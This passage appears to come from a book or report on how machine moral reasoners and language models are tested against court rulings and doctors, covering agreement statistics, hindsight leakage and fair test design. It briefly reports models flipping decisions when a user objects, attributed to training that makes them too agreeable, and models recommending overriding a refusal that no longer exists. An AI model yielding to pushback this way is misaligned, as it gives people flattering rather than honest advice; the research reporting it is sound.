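Meier and colleagues considered training METHAD on court judgments but decided against it, because facts that decide a legal case can be irrelevant to its ethics. That objection would not matter if the aim were to match judges, but the program would have few cases to learn from. Ruck Keene and colleagues reviewed 40 capacity disputes that the Court of Protection decided over ten years. If these were split in the same proportions as METHAD's cases, about 27 would be available for training.

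The usual ways of getting more from a small set of cases would not help much. Thoral and colleagues could design patients whose age, frailty and other features varied almost independently, and ask dozens of doctors about them. But courts take the disputes that arrive, in which severe illness, long treatment and loss of capacity tend to occur together, so a program can't easily identify which of them mattered. No judge has ruled on a version of BG's case in which her parents wanted treatment to continue. Somebody could invent that ruling and add it to the training set, as METHAD's builders did with their altered cases, but the program would then be learning from a guess about how the judge would have ruled. And since one judge usually decides each case at first instance, the rulings would not show how often another judge would have decided differently on the same facts.

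Long judgments are also hard to convert into METHAD's inputs. The program needs a number for the chance that treatment will improve a patient's life, but a judgment may contain pages on why two experts disagree about that chance. Reducing those pages to one number loses the disagreement. Extra inputs could preserve it, but the program would then have more connections to set and would need more cases, which the courts cannot supply.

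The judge also chooses which facts to include in a judgment, and writes it to explain a decision. A judge who is going to respect a refusal has good reason to describe the patient's wishes fully, while one who is going to override it may dwell on how the illness distorts them. A coder working from these texts would tend to record strong wishes in the first case and weak ones in the second, even if the two patients had said much the same thing. The program would then learn that strong wishes prevail, and would match the rulings well because its inputs already reflected the outcome. Researchers could avoid this by coding the facts from the evidence filed before the hearing, if they could get access to it. Language models can read a whole judgment without needing a coder's scores, but they are still limited to the facts the judge chose to include.

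## How closely do language models agree with courts and medical experts?

A language model reads a case as ordinary text, so nobody has to decide beforehand that a refusal scores 0.5 for autonomy or that an untried treatment is a factor. If the text mentions that a specialist unit turned the patient away, the model can use that fact even though no programmer created an input for it.

It is harder to see how a language model weighs considerations, however. Anyone could inspect the Dutch program's weights and work out that the case of the man with the facial growth was almost a tie. A language model generates its answer using billions of numbers set during training, none of which is labelled "autonomy". It can write out reasons, but these are part of the answer and may not describe how the model reached it. Researchers therefore mostly study the weighing by giving a model many cases and comparing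 its choices with people's.

The studies most similar to the Dutch test compare models with standards other than treatment rulings. One uses the opinions of medical boards that advise Turkish courts, and others use panels of doctors. Another has models decide appeal cases that were not selected for their medical content.

### Legal capacity in Turkey

Turkish civil courts send adults whose legal capacity is in doubt to a hospital board of three specialists, in forensic medicine, psychiatry and neurology. The board recommends a legal category, and the judge decides. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 234 of these cases. Each model received a summary of the medical findings and the relevant articles of the Turkish Civil Code, and had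 to choose one of five categories. The table shows how many of the board's recommendations each model matched.

| Board's recommendation | Cases | ChatGPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardianship because of mental illness or deficiency | 154 | 150 | 147 | 143 |
| Guardianship because of addiction or mismanaged money | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Guardianship at the person's own request, because of age, disability or illness | 27 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
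| A legal adviser for major transactions | 18 | 3 | 14 | 3 |
| No guardianship | 34 | 31 | 32 | 33 |
| Agreement rate | 234 | 82.5% | 86.3% | 79.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that subtracts what chance alone would produce:

kappa = (agreement rate - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

Chance agreement is high because the board and the models both put most people in the first category. A program that always chose that category would match the board 66% of the time. The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 49% for Gemini, so its kappa is (0.863 - 0.49) / (1 - 0.49), or 0.73.

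Each model matched the board on at least 176 of the 188 people for whom it recommended either extreme, guardianship for mental illness or no guardianship. The models did badly on the 45 people for whom the board recommended an intermediate measure, either a legal adviser or guardianship by request. Gemini matched the board on 22 of them, ChatGPT on 11 and Claude on nine.

In most of the errors on guardianship by request, the models instead recommended guardianship for mental illness, which a court can impose on someone who never asked for it. The summaries left out whether the person had asked, because the court files did not record it consistently, so the models lacked the fact that legally separates the two categories. Aydogan and colleagues think the models also gave too much weight to the diagnosis and too little to the person's remaining abilities, but their test can't separate this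 explanation from the missing information.

The missing fact also shows that people still encode the case when a model reads text. Two forensic specialists wrote the summaries without seeing the board's conclusion, and left out phrases that would have revealed it, such as a statement that the person needed continuous care. This is a sensible precaution against the bias that knowing the outcome can introduce. However, the sample summary still includes a psychiatrist's finding of impaired insight and judgement, so a specialist had already made much of the difficult assessment.

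Models may also be able to reach this level of agreement knowing little more than a person's diagnosis. The board recommended guardianship for mental illness for 102 of 112 people with dementia, and for 23 of 24 with moderate or severe intellectual disability. It recommended a legal adviser for nine of 12 with mild intellectual disability, and no guardianship for 24 of 39 with no recorded diagnosis. A simple rule based on these four patterns would match the board's recommendations for 158 of these 187 people, or 84%. The comparison favors the rule, because the rule comes from the same cases and leaves out the other 47 people, but it makes the models' 80% to 86% agreement look less impressive.

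### When the answer key is a panel of doctors

For *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (2025), Mugu, Carr and colleagues wrote 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy, including refusal of treatment, capacity and confidentiality. Five doctors from emergency medicine, surgery and radiology answered them, and the majority's answer counted as correct. ChatGPT-4o matched the majority in 27 cases, Llama 3.1 70b in 26 and Gemini 1.5 in 22. Gemini's kappa was zero, meaning its agreement with the majority was no better than chance.

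The researchers then revised the prompts until they could not reduce the number of disagreements any further. With the revised prompts, the models matched the doctors in 39, 40 and 38 cases, and their kappas rose from 0–0.32 to 0.73–0.82.

One example suggests how this happened. Rachel, aged nine, has broken her elbow at school and needs surgery that is not urgent, and a teacher has brought her to hospital. When asked whether the surgeon could proceed, Gemini answered yes, because surgery was in Rachel's best interests. When the question was changed to whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", Gemini answered no, because her parents had to consent. The new wording pointed to the issue that decides the case, and a doctor who already knew to ask about consent would have needed the model less.

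Mugu and colleagues measured the improvement on the same 44 cases they had used to revise the prompts. Without held-out cases, it is unknown how much of the improvement would carry over to new patients.

Doctors often disagree with each other, although the five doctors mostly agreed. In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70b write 1,248 deliberately ambiguous multiple-choice questions and then answer them. Twelve doctors each answered about a tenth of the questions. The doctors agreed with one another 55.9% of the time and with the models 57.9% of the time, while the models agreed with one another 76.8% of the time.

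By this measure, a model agreed with a doctor about as closely as another doctor did. That is a modest result, but a much higher figure may not have been possible. If 12 doctors split seven to five on a question with two possible answers, no answer can agree with more than seven of them.

The models could agree with one another and still be wrong, because they learn from overlapping collections of text and could share the same mistakes. Soffer and colleagues suggest that the models' consistency might make them useful consultants, but also that the doctors' disagreement may reflect conflicting but equally valid values. If so, a consultant that always gave the same answer would hide the choice between those values.

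Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, compared models only with one another, without an answer key. They gave 60 cases, typically 18 words long, to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Llama-3-8B. Claude refused to answer one. All five models gave the same answer in 32 of the other 59. Only Llama's answer differed in another 13, so the other four models agreed in 45. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement like Cohen's kappa but for more than two raters, was 0.55 for all five models.

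When models give different answers to a yes-or-no case, at least one of them must differ from a judge's answer. Models can also give the same answer for different reasons. The researchers compared the models' reasons in seven of the cases where every model answered no, and the main justifications differed materially in two. Under Horty's reason model, such a difference could change what later courts are allowed to decide.

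### Working backwards to the weights

If a model's weights are hidden, its choices may still reveal how much each principle counts. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, estimated this for 12 models and 25 American doctors from their choices in 50 dilemmas. Each dilemma offers two medically reasonable options, and each option has a tag of 1, 0 or -1 for every principle, depending on whether it promotes, leaves alone or violates that principle. The method assumes that choices follow a formula much like the Dutch one:

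log-odds of choosing the first option = sum over the four principles of (weight × difference between the options' tags)

Suppose a psychiatric patient can either be held in hospital against her will or be let go. Holding her promotes beneficence and non-maleficence but violates autonomy and justice, and letting her go does the reverse. The differences are then 2, 2, -2 and -2, in that order. With invented weights of 1 for autonomy and 0.5 for each of the others, the log-odds of holding her are 1 + 1 - 2 - 1 = -1, which means a 27% chance of choosing that option. Pontier and Hoorn used weights to derive choices, whereas Chandak and colleagues calculated the weights from observed choices and then converted them into shares that add up to 100%.

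Autonomy had a 44% share for the doctors as a group, but only 6% to 13% for GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. These four models were further from the doctors' pooled profile than 95% of the individual doctors were. The other eight models, including Gemini 3 Pro, were within the range of variation among the doctors.

The gap in autonomy looks very large partly because of how the method turns weights into shares. If one principle's weight is 0.5 higher than another's, its share is nearly seven times as large. The tags are also debatable. When eight other doctors retagged the options, pairs of them agreed on only 59% of the tags. With the new tags, the order of the models by distance from the doctors changed little, but the full ranking of the four principles stayed the same for only two of the 12 models. The finding that GPT 5.2 decides differently from most of these doctors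 is therefore more secure than any claim about which principle it puts first.

The formula also has the weakness that the six treatment refusals revealed in the Dutch weighted sum. A doctor who, like the ethicists, treats full autonomy as decisive has no single weight for autonomy, but the method will calculate one anyway.

The models were far more consistent than the doctors. Chandak and colleagues asked each model about each case ten times, at a setting that allows its answers to vary, and 11 of the 12 gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases. Yet in 24 of the 50 cases, neither option had the support of more than 70% of the doctors. The models' answers varied no more in the cases that divided the doctors most than in the others, so asking a model again would not reveal that a case was controversial. BAIT, the Amsterdam program for intensive care, was designed to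 reveal such controversy.

The models' written replies usually discussed values on both sides before recommending an option. If asked again, the same model would probably have given an equally balanced discussion and reached the same conclusion, so a reader could mistake the balance for open-mindedness.

People who deploy a model can also shift its emphasis with written instructions. *MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten openly available models different ethical policies and had other models score how well each reply dealt with the four principles. On 400 clinical dilemmas, a policy drawn from World Health Organization (WHO) guidance raised the score for autonomy in nine of the ten models, while a short instruction to "first, do no harm" lowered it in eight. For Llama-3-8B, the WHO policy lowered the scores for all four principles.

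These scores describe what a reply discusses, rather than which option it recommends, so they don't measure how many verdicts would change. Still, anyone reporting that a model agrees with judges would have to say what instructions it had, because a plain-English instruction can have some of the same effect as an ambition level, and nobody knows how large a weight it adds.

### How far can an advocate sway a model?

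Judges hear arguments from both sides, whereas the models in these studies mostly received only a description of the case. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, gave models arguments from both sides in 15 appeal cases, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each case. Four models wrote the arguments, and another 20 set-ups then acted as judge. Some of these set-ups used the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

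Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side, which separated the advocate's quality from the merits of the case. If a judge ignored the quality of the arguments, every advocate should have won about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured how far the results departed from 50%. In the most unequal pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against the older GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won 67% of cases judged by Gemini 3 Pro, 72% of those judged by GPT-5.1 and 73% of those judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5, with all three judges at their higher reasoning settings. It won 90% of those judged by DeepSeek's chat model.

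Some of this is desirable, because a judge should be open to a better argument. But it isn't clear that the models were responding to better legal reasoning. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of the arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100. Both graduates and the models rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, but only the models rated GPT-4o's lowest. If a hospital had a better advocate than a patient's family, a model acting as judge might favour the hospital for reasons a lawyer would not recognise as merit.

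The order of the arguments also affected the models' decisions, although it has no legal significance. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decision in 11% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 17% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 18%. GPT-5 nano, a small model, changed its decision in 58% when set to reason as little as possible. In the main experiment, this set-up had seemed the hardest to persuade, apparently because its decisions were close to random. A low persuadability score can therefore reflect either firm judgement or near-random decisions.

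Suttle and Lillis also asked each model to decide a case without arguments, then showed it an argument for the opposite side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of cases when the conversation didn't include that decision, and in 55% when it did and the argument came as the user's reply. They attribute this difference to training that makes models too likely to agree with the user. GPT-5.1 changed its decision slightly less often when it could see what it had decided earlier. A clinician who objected to a model's advice in the same conversation might therefore get a different answer simply by objecting.

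Suttle and Lillis's figures also give a rough rate of agreement with real courts, although their study did not treat the courts' decisions as correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly favoured one side in 13 of the 15 cases, and that side had won in six of them. GPT-5.1 agreed with the court in five of the 11 cases where it clearly favoured one side, and Gemini 3 Pro in six of 12. Overall, the models agreed with the courts 17 times out of 36, about the rate expected by chance.

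The models may still reason well about law, since the dissenting judges also disagreed with the result. The same generation of models matched the Turkish boards about 80% to 86% of the time. The agreement rate depends heavily on how difficult the cases are, so a researcher could raise or lower it considerably by choosing different ones.

### A refusal that was no longer there

A model may also match the accepted answer to a well-known case because it recognises the story. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group and medical school, and colleagues in Israel tested this in *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (2025) by changing a crucial detail in familiar puzzles and dilemmas. In one dilemma, parents refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds, and the usual answer is to override them. When the researchers changed the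 case so that the parents consented, models still recommended overriding their refusal.

According to *Potential medical ethics errors in AI* (2025), a report in the medical laboratory trade magazine MLO, the models sometimes failed to notice such changes and usually went back to the well-known answer. The models included OpenAI's o1, which is built to reason at length before it replies.

The Dutch program had no error of this kind. If someone had entered a 1 for autonomy because the parents agreed, the weighted sum would have changed at once. A language model can be given the new fact in plain words and still answer the original question. On the original story, its answer would have matched the expected one, which would have hidden the problem. Published rulings in a model's training data raise a similar difficulty.

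Chandak and colleagues ran a related test on three recent models. When they reworded the sentences that carried the ethical conflict, fewer than 9% of the models' choices changed, compared with 3% when they repeated the original case. When they reversed the ethical content of those sentences, 23% changed, so the models were responding to meaning as well as wording. It is less clear whether more choices should have changed, because reversing one consideration need not reverse the right decision if other considerations still support it. The transfusion story is a clearer test, because once the parents have agreed, there is no refusal to override.

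### What newer models might change

The tested versions range from GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and companies have since released stronger ones. The low starting scores of ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 on the autonomy cases are the results most likely to be out of date. A newer model may well notice without a hint that a nine-year-old's parents have to consent to surgery. It may also notice the change in the altered transfusion story, particularly now that the story has been widely reported, so a fair test would need new alterations.

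Stronger models may also be harder to sway. In the one-sided test, the large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI generally held their position better than the small ones, but Claude's response to seeing its own earlier decision suggests that this doesn't always hold.

Even a more capable model could not read a guardianship request that the summary leaves out, or agree with every doctor on an evenly divided panel. The inferred priorities could move in either direction, because companies change how they train their models as well as how capable the models are.

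Results can also go out of date quickly. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before Suttle and Lillis could run their follow-up tests, so they used Gemini 3.1 Pro and repeated some of the original trials for comparison. A hospital that chose a model because it agreed with experts would need to check that agreement again whenever the supplier replaced the model.

### The judge who asked ChatGPT

The Colombian judge Juan Manuel Padilla asked ChatGPT legal questions about autistic children's right to health care, and included the questions and answers in his reasons for a ruling on an autistic boy's care. The boy's mother wanted his health insurer to stop charging for his appointments and therapy and to cover his transport, because the family could not afford the costs. Padilla heard the case on appeal and decided in the boy's favour on 30 January 2023. La Página's *Resuelven en Colombia el primer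 caso jurídico* quotes him as saying that such tools could help to draft texts but were not meant to replace judges.

Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in August 2024 (Corte Constitucional, *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, 2024). It considered both the boy's right to health care and whether Padilla's use of ChatGPT had made the proceedings unfair. According to an Italian commentary, *La sentenza T-323/2024*, the court found that he had not violated the right to due process. The court ordered the insurer to stop charging the boy these fees and to authorise transport for him and a companion. It also set out guidelines for judges' use of AI and had the ruling sent to every court in the country, with an official summary by the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), which administers the courts.

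ChatGPT, Padilla and the Constitutional Court all seem to have favoured the boy, but these are not three independent opinions, because Padilla chose the questions and had ChatGPT's answers when he finished his reasons. A judge who reads a model's answer before deciding may be influenced by it, while one who asks afterwards can include the answer only if it supports the decision. Either way, the published ruling is likely to agree with the model.

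The Constitutional Court reviewed the case afresh, but the ruling it reviewed included ChatGPT's answers. The model had probably also been trained on Colombian laws and judgments on the subject, so it may have been repeating the rule the judges were about to apply. An independent comparison would have required someone to give ChatGPT the facts in neutral terms, without choosing the legal questions for it, and to record its answer without showing it to Padilla.

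## What does agreement with judges show?

ChatGPT and Padilla may have agreed partly because he had its answers when he finished writing his reasons. A program can also match a judge without understanding the case in ways that are harder to spot. An agreement rate can rest on too few cases or measure something other than what the builder intended.

### Three out of three

The Dutch program matched all three court rulings, but it could match a much smaller share of a very large number of similar rulings. A program that chose between two options by tossing a coin would match all three one time in eight.

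Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a program that matches all of *n* cases, the lower end of the range is the true rate at which a perfect run would happen only 2.5% of the time:

lower limit = 0.025^(1/*n*)

For three rulings, the lower limit on the true match rate is 29%, and for the six treatment refusals it is 54%. So a program that fails to match most similar rulings could still have matched those three. To rule out a true rate below 90% with a one-sided test at the 5% level, a program needs 29 matches without a miss. A program with a 90% rate would match 29 in a row 4.7% of the time, but 28 in a row 5.2% of the time. If the program misses once, it needs 46 cases in total.

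Even these figures are generous, because they are calculated as if the cases were a random sample. Researchers who want to show how a model handles a conflict between two kinds of autonomy will naturally look for cases that contain one. Readers also need to know how many cases the builders tried. Nothing suggests that the Dutch group discarded any rulings, but a program that agrees with judges 50% of the time, if tested on ten rulings, would match at least three about 95% of the time.

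### How hard was the test to fail?

A match is also less impressive if many programs would have achieved it. Suppose that Pontier and Hoorn had kept the weight for autonomy at 1 and retained their extra rule for fully autonomous patients, but had picked the weights for non-maleficence (*N*) and beneficence (*B*) at random between 0 and 1 instead of setting them at 0.74 and 0.52. To match each of the ethicists' verdicts, the weights would have to meet a condition.

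| Refusal | Condition for matching the ethicists | Share of settings that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, irrational fear | *N* + *B* more than 0.5 | 87.5% |
| Life-saving antibiotic, religious belief | *N* + *B* less than 1.75 | 97% |
| Antibiotic against mild complications, religious belief | *N* + *B* less than 3.5 | 100% |
| Relief of virus symptoms, false rumours | *B* less than 1 | 100% |
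| Chemotherapy, denial of cancer | *N* + *B* more than 1 | 50% |
| Removal of facial growth, probable depression | *B* more than 0.5 | 50% |
| All six | *B* between 0.5 and 1, *N* + *B* between 1 and 1.75 | 34% |

About a third of all settings match the judges in all six cases. Almost any setting would match them on three of the refusals, and any setting that gets the cancer patient right also gets the man with the irrational fear right. The cancer patient and the man with the facial growth therefore provide almost all of the test, so matching all six cases is little more evidence than matching those two.

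The six verdicts don't support the order of the weights either. In 68% of the settings that match all six, beneficence (providing benefit) outweighs non-maleficence (avoiding harm), the reverse of the order that Pontier and Hoorn chose. Weights picked at random with beneficence above non-maleficence would have had a 47% chance of matching every verdict, compared with 22% for weights picked in the published order. The case for giving non-maleficence more weight than beneficence therefore rests entirely on the rule that Pontier and Hoorn took from the Andersons.

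The exact percentages depend on treating every setting between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which is only one way to count. The calculation also holds the input scores fixed, although there is more freedom in choosing those than in choosing the settings. In the model used for the three court rulings, each option needs six scores for autonomy, one for harm and one for benefit, so reproducing a single choice among three options takes 24 scores.

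### A court that usually says yes

If a court granted 85 of 100 applications to treat patients against their will, a program that always answered "grant" would agree with the court 85% of the time without reading the files. It would also match three rulings in a row 61% of the time.

Cohen's kappa shows that this program agrees with the court no more often than expected by chance. The court grants 85% of the applications and the program grants all of them, so chance agreement is (0.85 × 1) + (0.15 × 0), or 0.85. The observed agreement is also 0.85, so kappa is (0.85 - 0.85) / (1 - 0.85), which is zero. A second invented program reads the files, but wrongly grants some applications and wrongly refuses others.

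| Program | Matches among 85 grants | Matches among 15 refusals | Agreement rate | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always grants | 85 | 0 | 85% | 85% | 0 |
| Reads the files | 75 | 10 | 85% | 71% | 0.48 |

The two programs agree with the judges equally often, but the first would authorise force against all 15 patients whom the court protected, and the second against five of them.

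In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4, a since-superseded OpenAI model, the facts of 22 freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court had found a violation in 17 of them. The model agreed with the Court in 17 cases under two of the three sets of instructions tested, and in 18 under the third. Answering "violation" every time would also have matched the Court in 17 cases.

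Kappa can also mislead when nearly all the cases get the same rating. In the same study, three law students checked whether each of the model's answers contained the steps of the proper legal test. They agreed 97% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.14, because the steps were almost always present and the students would have agreed about 96% of the time by chance. A low kappa can therefore mean either that the raters disagreed or that the cases were too similar to test their agreement. Researchers should publish the full count of matches and misses for each outcome so that readers can calculate both percent agreement and kappa.

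### Facts written after the decision

Much of the research on predicting judges' decisions uses the European Court of Human Rights, because it publishes its judgments online in a standard format. In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) trained programs on word sequences from 584 judgments about torture, fair trials and private life. Half of the judgments had found a violation, so guessing would have scored 50%. The programs scored 79% on average, even though the researchers had removed the section that announces the outcome. The section that sets out the facts predicted the decision best.

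But the Court writes the facts section itself. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that the Court might word it to fit the outcome, though they gave three reasons to think the problem is limited: the Court mostly takes its facts from national courts, it cannot openly show bias, and the parties seldom dispute its account of the facts.

Even if all of that is true, the emphasis can still reveal the outcome. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) describes this risk in cases where a state has a duty to take active steps to protect people's rights. The Court may highlight the authorities' failures when it finds a violation, and their efforts when it doesn't. A program could learn this difference even if every sentence is accurate. *LAR-ECHR* (2024), which introduces another set of European cases, goes further, stating that the judges publish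 as "facts" only the information that supports their decision. That is probably too strong if the parties usually accept the Court's account, but it is right to worry that the decision shapes how the facts are presented.

Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*. When the European Court takes an application seriously, it often sends the accused government a summary of the applicant's account, with questions, years before it gives judgment. The researchers described the same cases using either this early summary or the facts in the final judgment. They trained three programs on each type of description and tested them on later cases. The table shows the best agreement rate in each year, next to the rate for always answering "violation".

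| Year of the test cases | Always "violation" | Facts from the final judgment | Facts from the early summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| 2019 | 58% | 92% | 67% |
| 2020 | 67% | 62% | 65% |

In 2018 and 2019, the programs lost about 20 to 25 percentage points when they worked from summaries that the Court had written before it decided. Length did not explain the loss, because a program did about as well as before when it read the judgments' facts cut to the length of the summaries. But the summaries also leave out the government's side, so some of the loss comes from missing information and only the rest from hindsight.

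In 2020, the programs that read the final judgments did much worse than in any other year, and no program did better than always predicting a violation. The researchers had trained the programs on equal numbers of each outcome, so they could not learn that violations were more common. Medvedeva and colleagues looked for a change in the cases, the states or the Court's policies and found none. A team that had tested its program only on 2019 would have reported 92% without knowing how much that figure could drop in another year.

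Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2022), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, argue that researchers need to understand their legal data before deciding what task a program can perform on it. A program that reads a finished judgment is classifying a decision that already exists. It can forecast a decision only from documents that existed before the decision was made.

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, looked for phrases that give away the outcome in short summaries of British employment tribunal decisions. A language model had written the summaries under instructions to leave out the outcome, but legal experts still found signs of it in about a quarter of the test claims. The researchers then had a language model pick out 200 revealing three-word phrases, such as "claimant failed to", from the 5,000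 that their best program used.

The full program scored 62 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to winning, losing and other outcomes. A version given only the 200 phrases scored 56, and two legal experts who read the same summaries as the full program scored about 51. Few people would say the 200-phrase program was better at law than the experts, although it scored higher. Yet when the researchers removed the phrases and retrained the full program, it still scored almost 62, so it was using other information in the summaries.

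Watson and colleagues take this as a sign that useful information remains after the giveaways are removed. They may be right, but their list of giveaways is rough. On a sample of 30 phrases, a law professor agreed with the language model only 53% of the time about which ones gave away the outcome. One phrase on the list, "unauthorised deduction from", seems to name a type of claim about unpaid wages, and a program could simply learn from it that such claims often succeed. Other giveaways could easily be missing from the list. So the European comparison probably overstates the effect of hindsight, and the tribunal experiment probably understates it.

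Some studies don't try to keep the court's decision out of the text they give the model. In *Can Large Language Models Predict the Outcome of Judicial Decisions?*, Kmainasi, Shahroor and Al-Ghraibah (2025) gave models both the facts and the court's reasons in Saudi commercial cases and asked for the judgment. In their sample case, the court already explains in its reasons that the company has to repay the money.

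### Coders and models that know the ruling

A program that needs numbers instead of text has the same problem, because a person who has read the ruling may unintentionally let it influence the scores they enter.

Knowing the judges' rulings can raise a program's agreement with them even if it only slightly influences how the coder scores the cases. Suppose a researcher encodes 40 cases. In 24 of them, any reasonable scores lead the program to the judge's decision. In the other 16, the coder could defend either of two scores, which lead to opposite results. A coder who doesn't know the rulings will match the judge in about half of these doubtful cases, for a total of about 32 out of 40, or 80%. With the same program, a coder who knows the rulings and leans the judge's way in three quarters of the doubtful cases will reach 36, or 90%.

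A language model can reproduce a ruling because the ruling was in its training data. In early trials, Raina and colleagues found that models had memorised European Court cases, especially famous ones. The researchers therefore used only cases that the Court had published since April 2025. But GPT-5.4's training data ran to the end of August 2025, so about half of the cases could still have been in it. Testing an older model would have left more cases outside the training data, but the result would have been less informative about current models.

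Watson and colleagues point out that newspaper reports, legal commentary and later judgments can also reveal an outcome. Removing names from a medical case would not help much. Few patients have been admitted to eating disorder units 27 times, and a model trained on text about Patricia could probably identify her from that detail alone.

### How often would another judge agree?

Perfect agreement with judges would be an odd target if judges would often decide the same case differently from one another. A court normally hears each dispute once, so researchers have to compare judges across many similar disputes to find out whether they would. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) used 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live to test whether individual judges' habits affect the outcome. No court has nearly that many rulings on forced feeding to compare.

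Suppose 80% of judges would decide each case one way and 20% the other. Two judges picked at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A program that always chose the majority's answer would match a randomly chosen judge 80% of the time, and no program given only the facts of the case could do better. A score of 80% would therefore be excellent, and higher than a typical judge would get. A score of 95% over a large number of cases would suggest that the program had information about the outcome or about which judge was sitting.

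The ceiling is higher when several judges decide together. If seven judges with the same 80-20 split voted independently, their majority would give the more popular answer 97% of the time. Real judges discuss cases before they vote, so the true figure may differ. The European Court often sits in chambers of seven, while a single judge usually decides a case in the Court of Protection. A method that predicts the European Court well could therefore do noticeably worse on English medical cases, even if its reasoning were equally good on both.

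If a fifth of judges would respect a patient's refusal of treatment and the rest would override it, a program that always sides with the majority will match more rulings than one that sometimes sides with the minority. This is true whichever side is right.

### The disputes that reach a judge

Courts see an unusual sample of disputes. According to provisional figures that Aletras and colleagues quote, the European Court rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications in 2015, most of them in single-judge decisions, and gave 891 judgments on whether a violation had occurred. The Court doesn't publish the rejected cases, so no program could learn from their text.

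This filtering changes the base rate. Most of the judgments in these studies found a violation, but most applications to the Court fail long before judgment. A program that learned from these judgments that violations are common would greatly overestimate the chance that a randomly chosen application succeeds.

Many medical disputes also end before a judge rules, because families and doctors usually come to agree and a hospital whose lawyers expect to lose may drop its application. A program's agreement with the remaining rulings is therefore evidence about how it handles contested cases that were worth the cost of a hearing. A hospital can't tell from that agreement rate whether the program would do better on everyday decisions, where the answer is often clearer, or worse, because it would have had no examples of cases in which everybody sensibly agreed to do nothing.

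### The right outcome for the wrong reason

Even with a large, clean and representative set of rulings, a program could match a judge's decision through reasoning that would fail for the next patient. The Dutch program may have done this in the case of the man who had signed a self-binding declaration, since its formulas did not include his signature.

Programs that work on text can base their predictions on stranger things. In the work by Aletras and colleagues, one group of words that counted towards a violation of the right to a fair trial included "January", "February" and "September". These words may be relevant because a long list of dates can indicate a slow trial, and excessive delay can itself be a violation. But the mention of a month is not a legal reason to find a trial unfair.

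Raina and colleagues measured whether the model reasoned better when it predicted the outcome correctly. The students compared the model's written reasoning with the Court's and scored its thoroughness out of 5. The average score was 4.27 when the prediction was correct and 4.20 when it was wrong, and the correlation was 0.08, which is close to zero. With instructions from a legal expert that spelled out the four steps of the legal test, the model produced its best reasoning but matched the Court's decision in one fewer case than with no guidance.

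The scores were nearly all high, and only about a fifth of the predictions were wrong, so the study could have missed a modest link. A well-reasoned answer that differs from the Court's may also be a defensible view of a hard case. Still, the result does not support the common assumption that a model that predicts well must reason well.

In one case, Turkish prison authorities had refused to hand over printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The Court accepted the refusal because messages could be hidden among the pages and staff could not be expected to check every page. Neither of the two answers that the students graded brought out this practical point. One also suggested that the refusal was probably unlawful, which would have settled the case in the prisoner's favour, but the rest of the answer did not take this into account.

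### What a fair test would look like

A better test of a medical moral reasoner would start before the hearing, when nobody knows the outcome. Two people would independently encode the case from the statements and expert reports that the parties have filed, and the researchers would report how often the two agreed. The researchers would also take the list of options from the filings. If they took it from the judgment, it might include the judge's compromise only because the judge had thought of it.

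The builders would then freeze the program, including its weights, extra rules and any instructions to a language model, and publish its answer before the judge rules. *JURI SAYS*, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, presents a similar system for the European Court, a website that makes predictions from the Court's early summaries and shows them beside the actual decisions. If the answer is published first, the ruling can't influence the coder or appear in the model's training data. It also becomes harder to leave out wrong predictions without anyone noticing.

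The program's score would need to be compared with those of simple methods, such as always choosing the most common outcome or copying the most similar earlier ruling. Copying can be hard to beat. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Legal Judgment Prediction*, Shui, Cao and colleagues (2023) tested ways to predict the criminal charge in Chinese cases from 112 options, and a vote among the 17 past cases with the most similar wording was correct 58% of the time. In their simulations, once the search for similar cases was good enough, copying the charge from a similar case was more accurate than showing that case to ChatGPT and having it choose.

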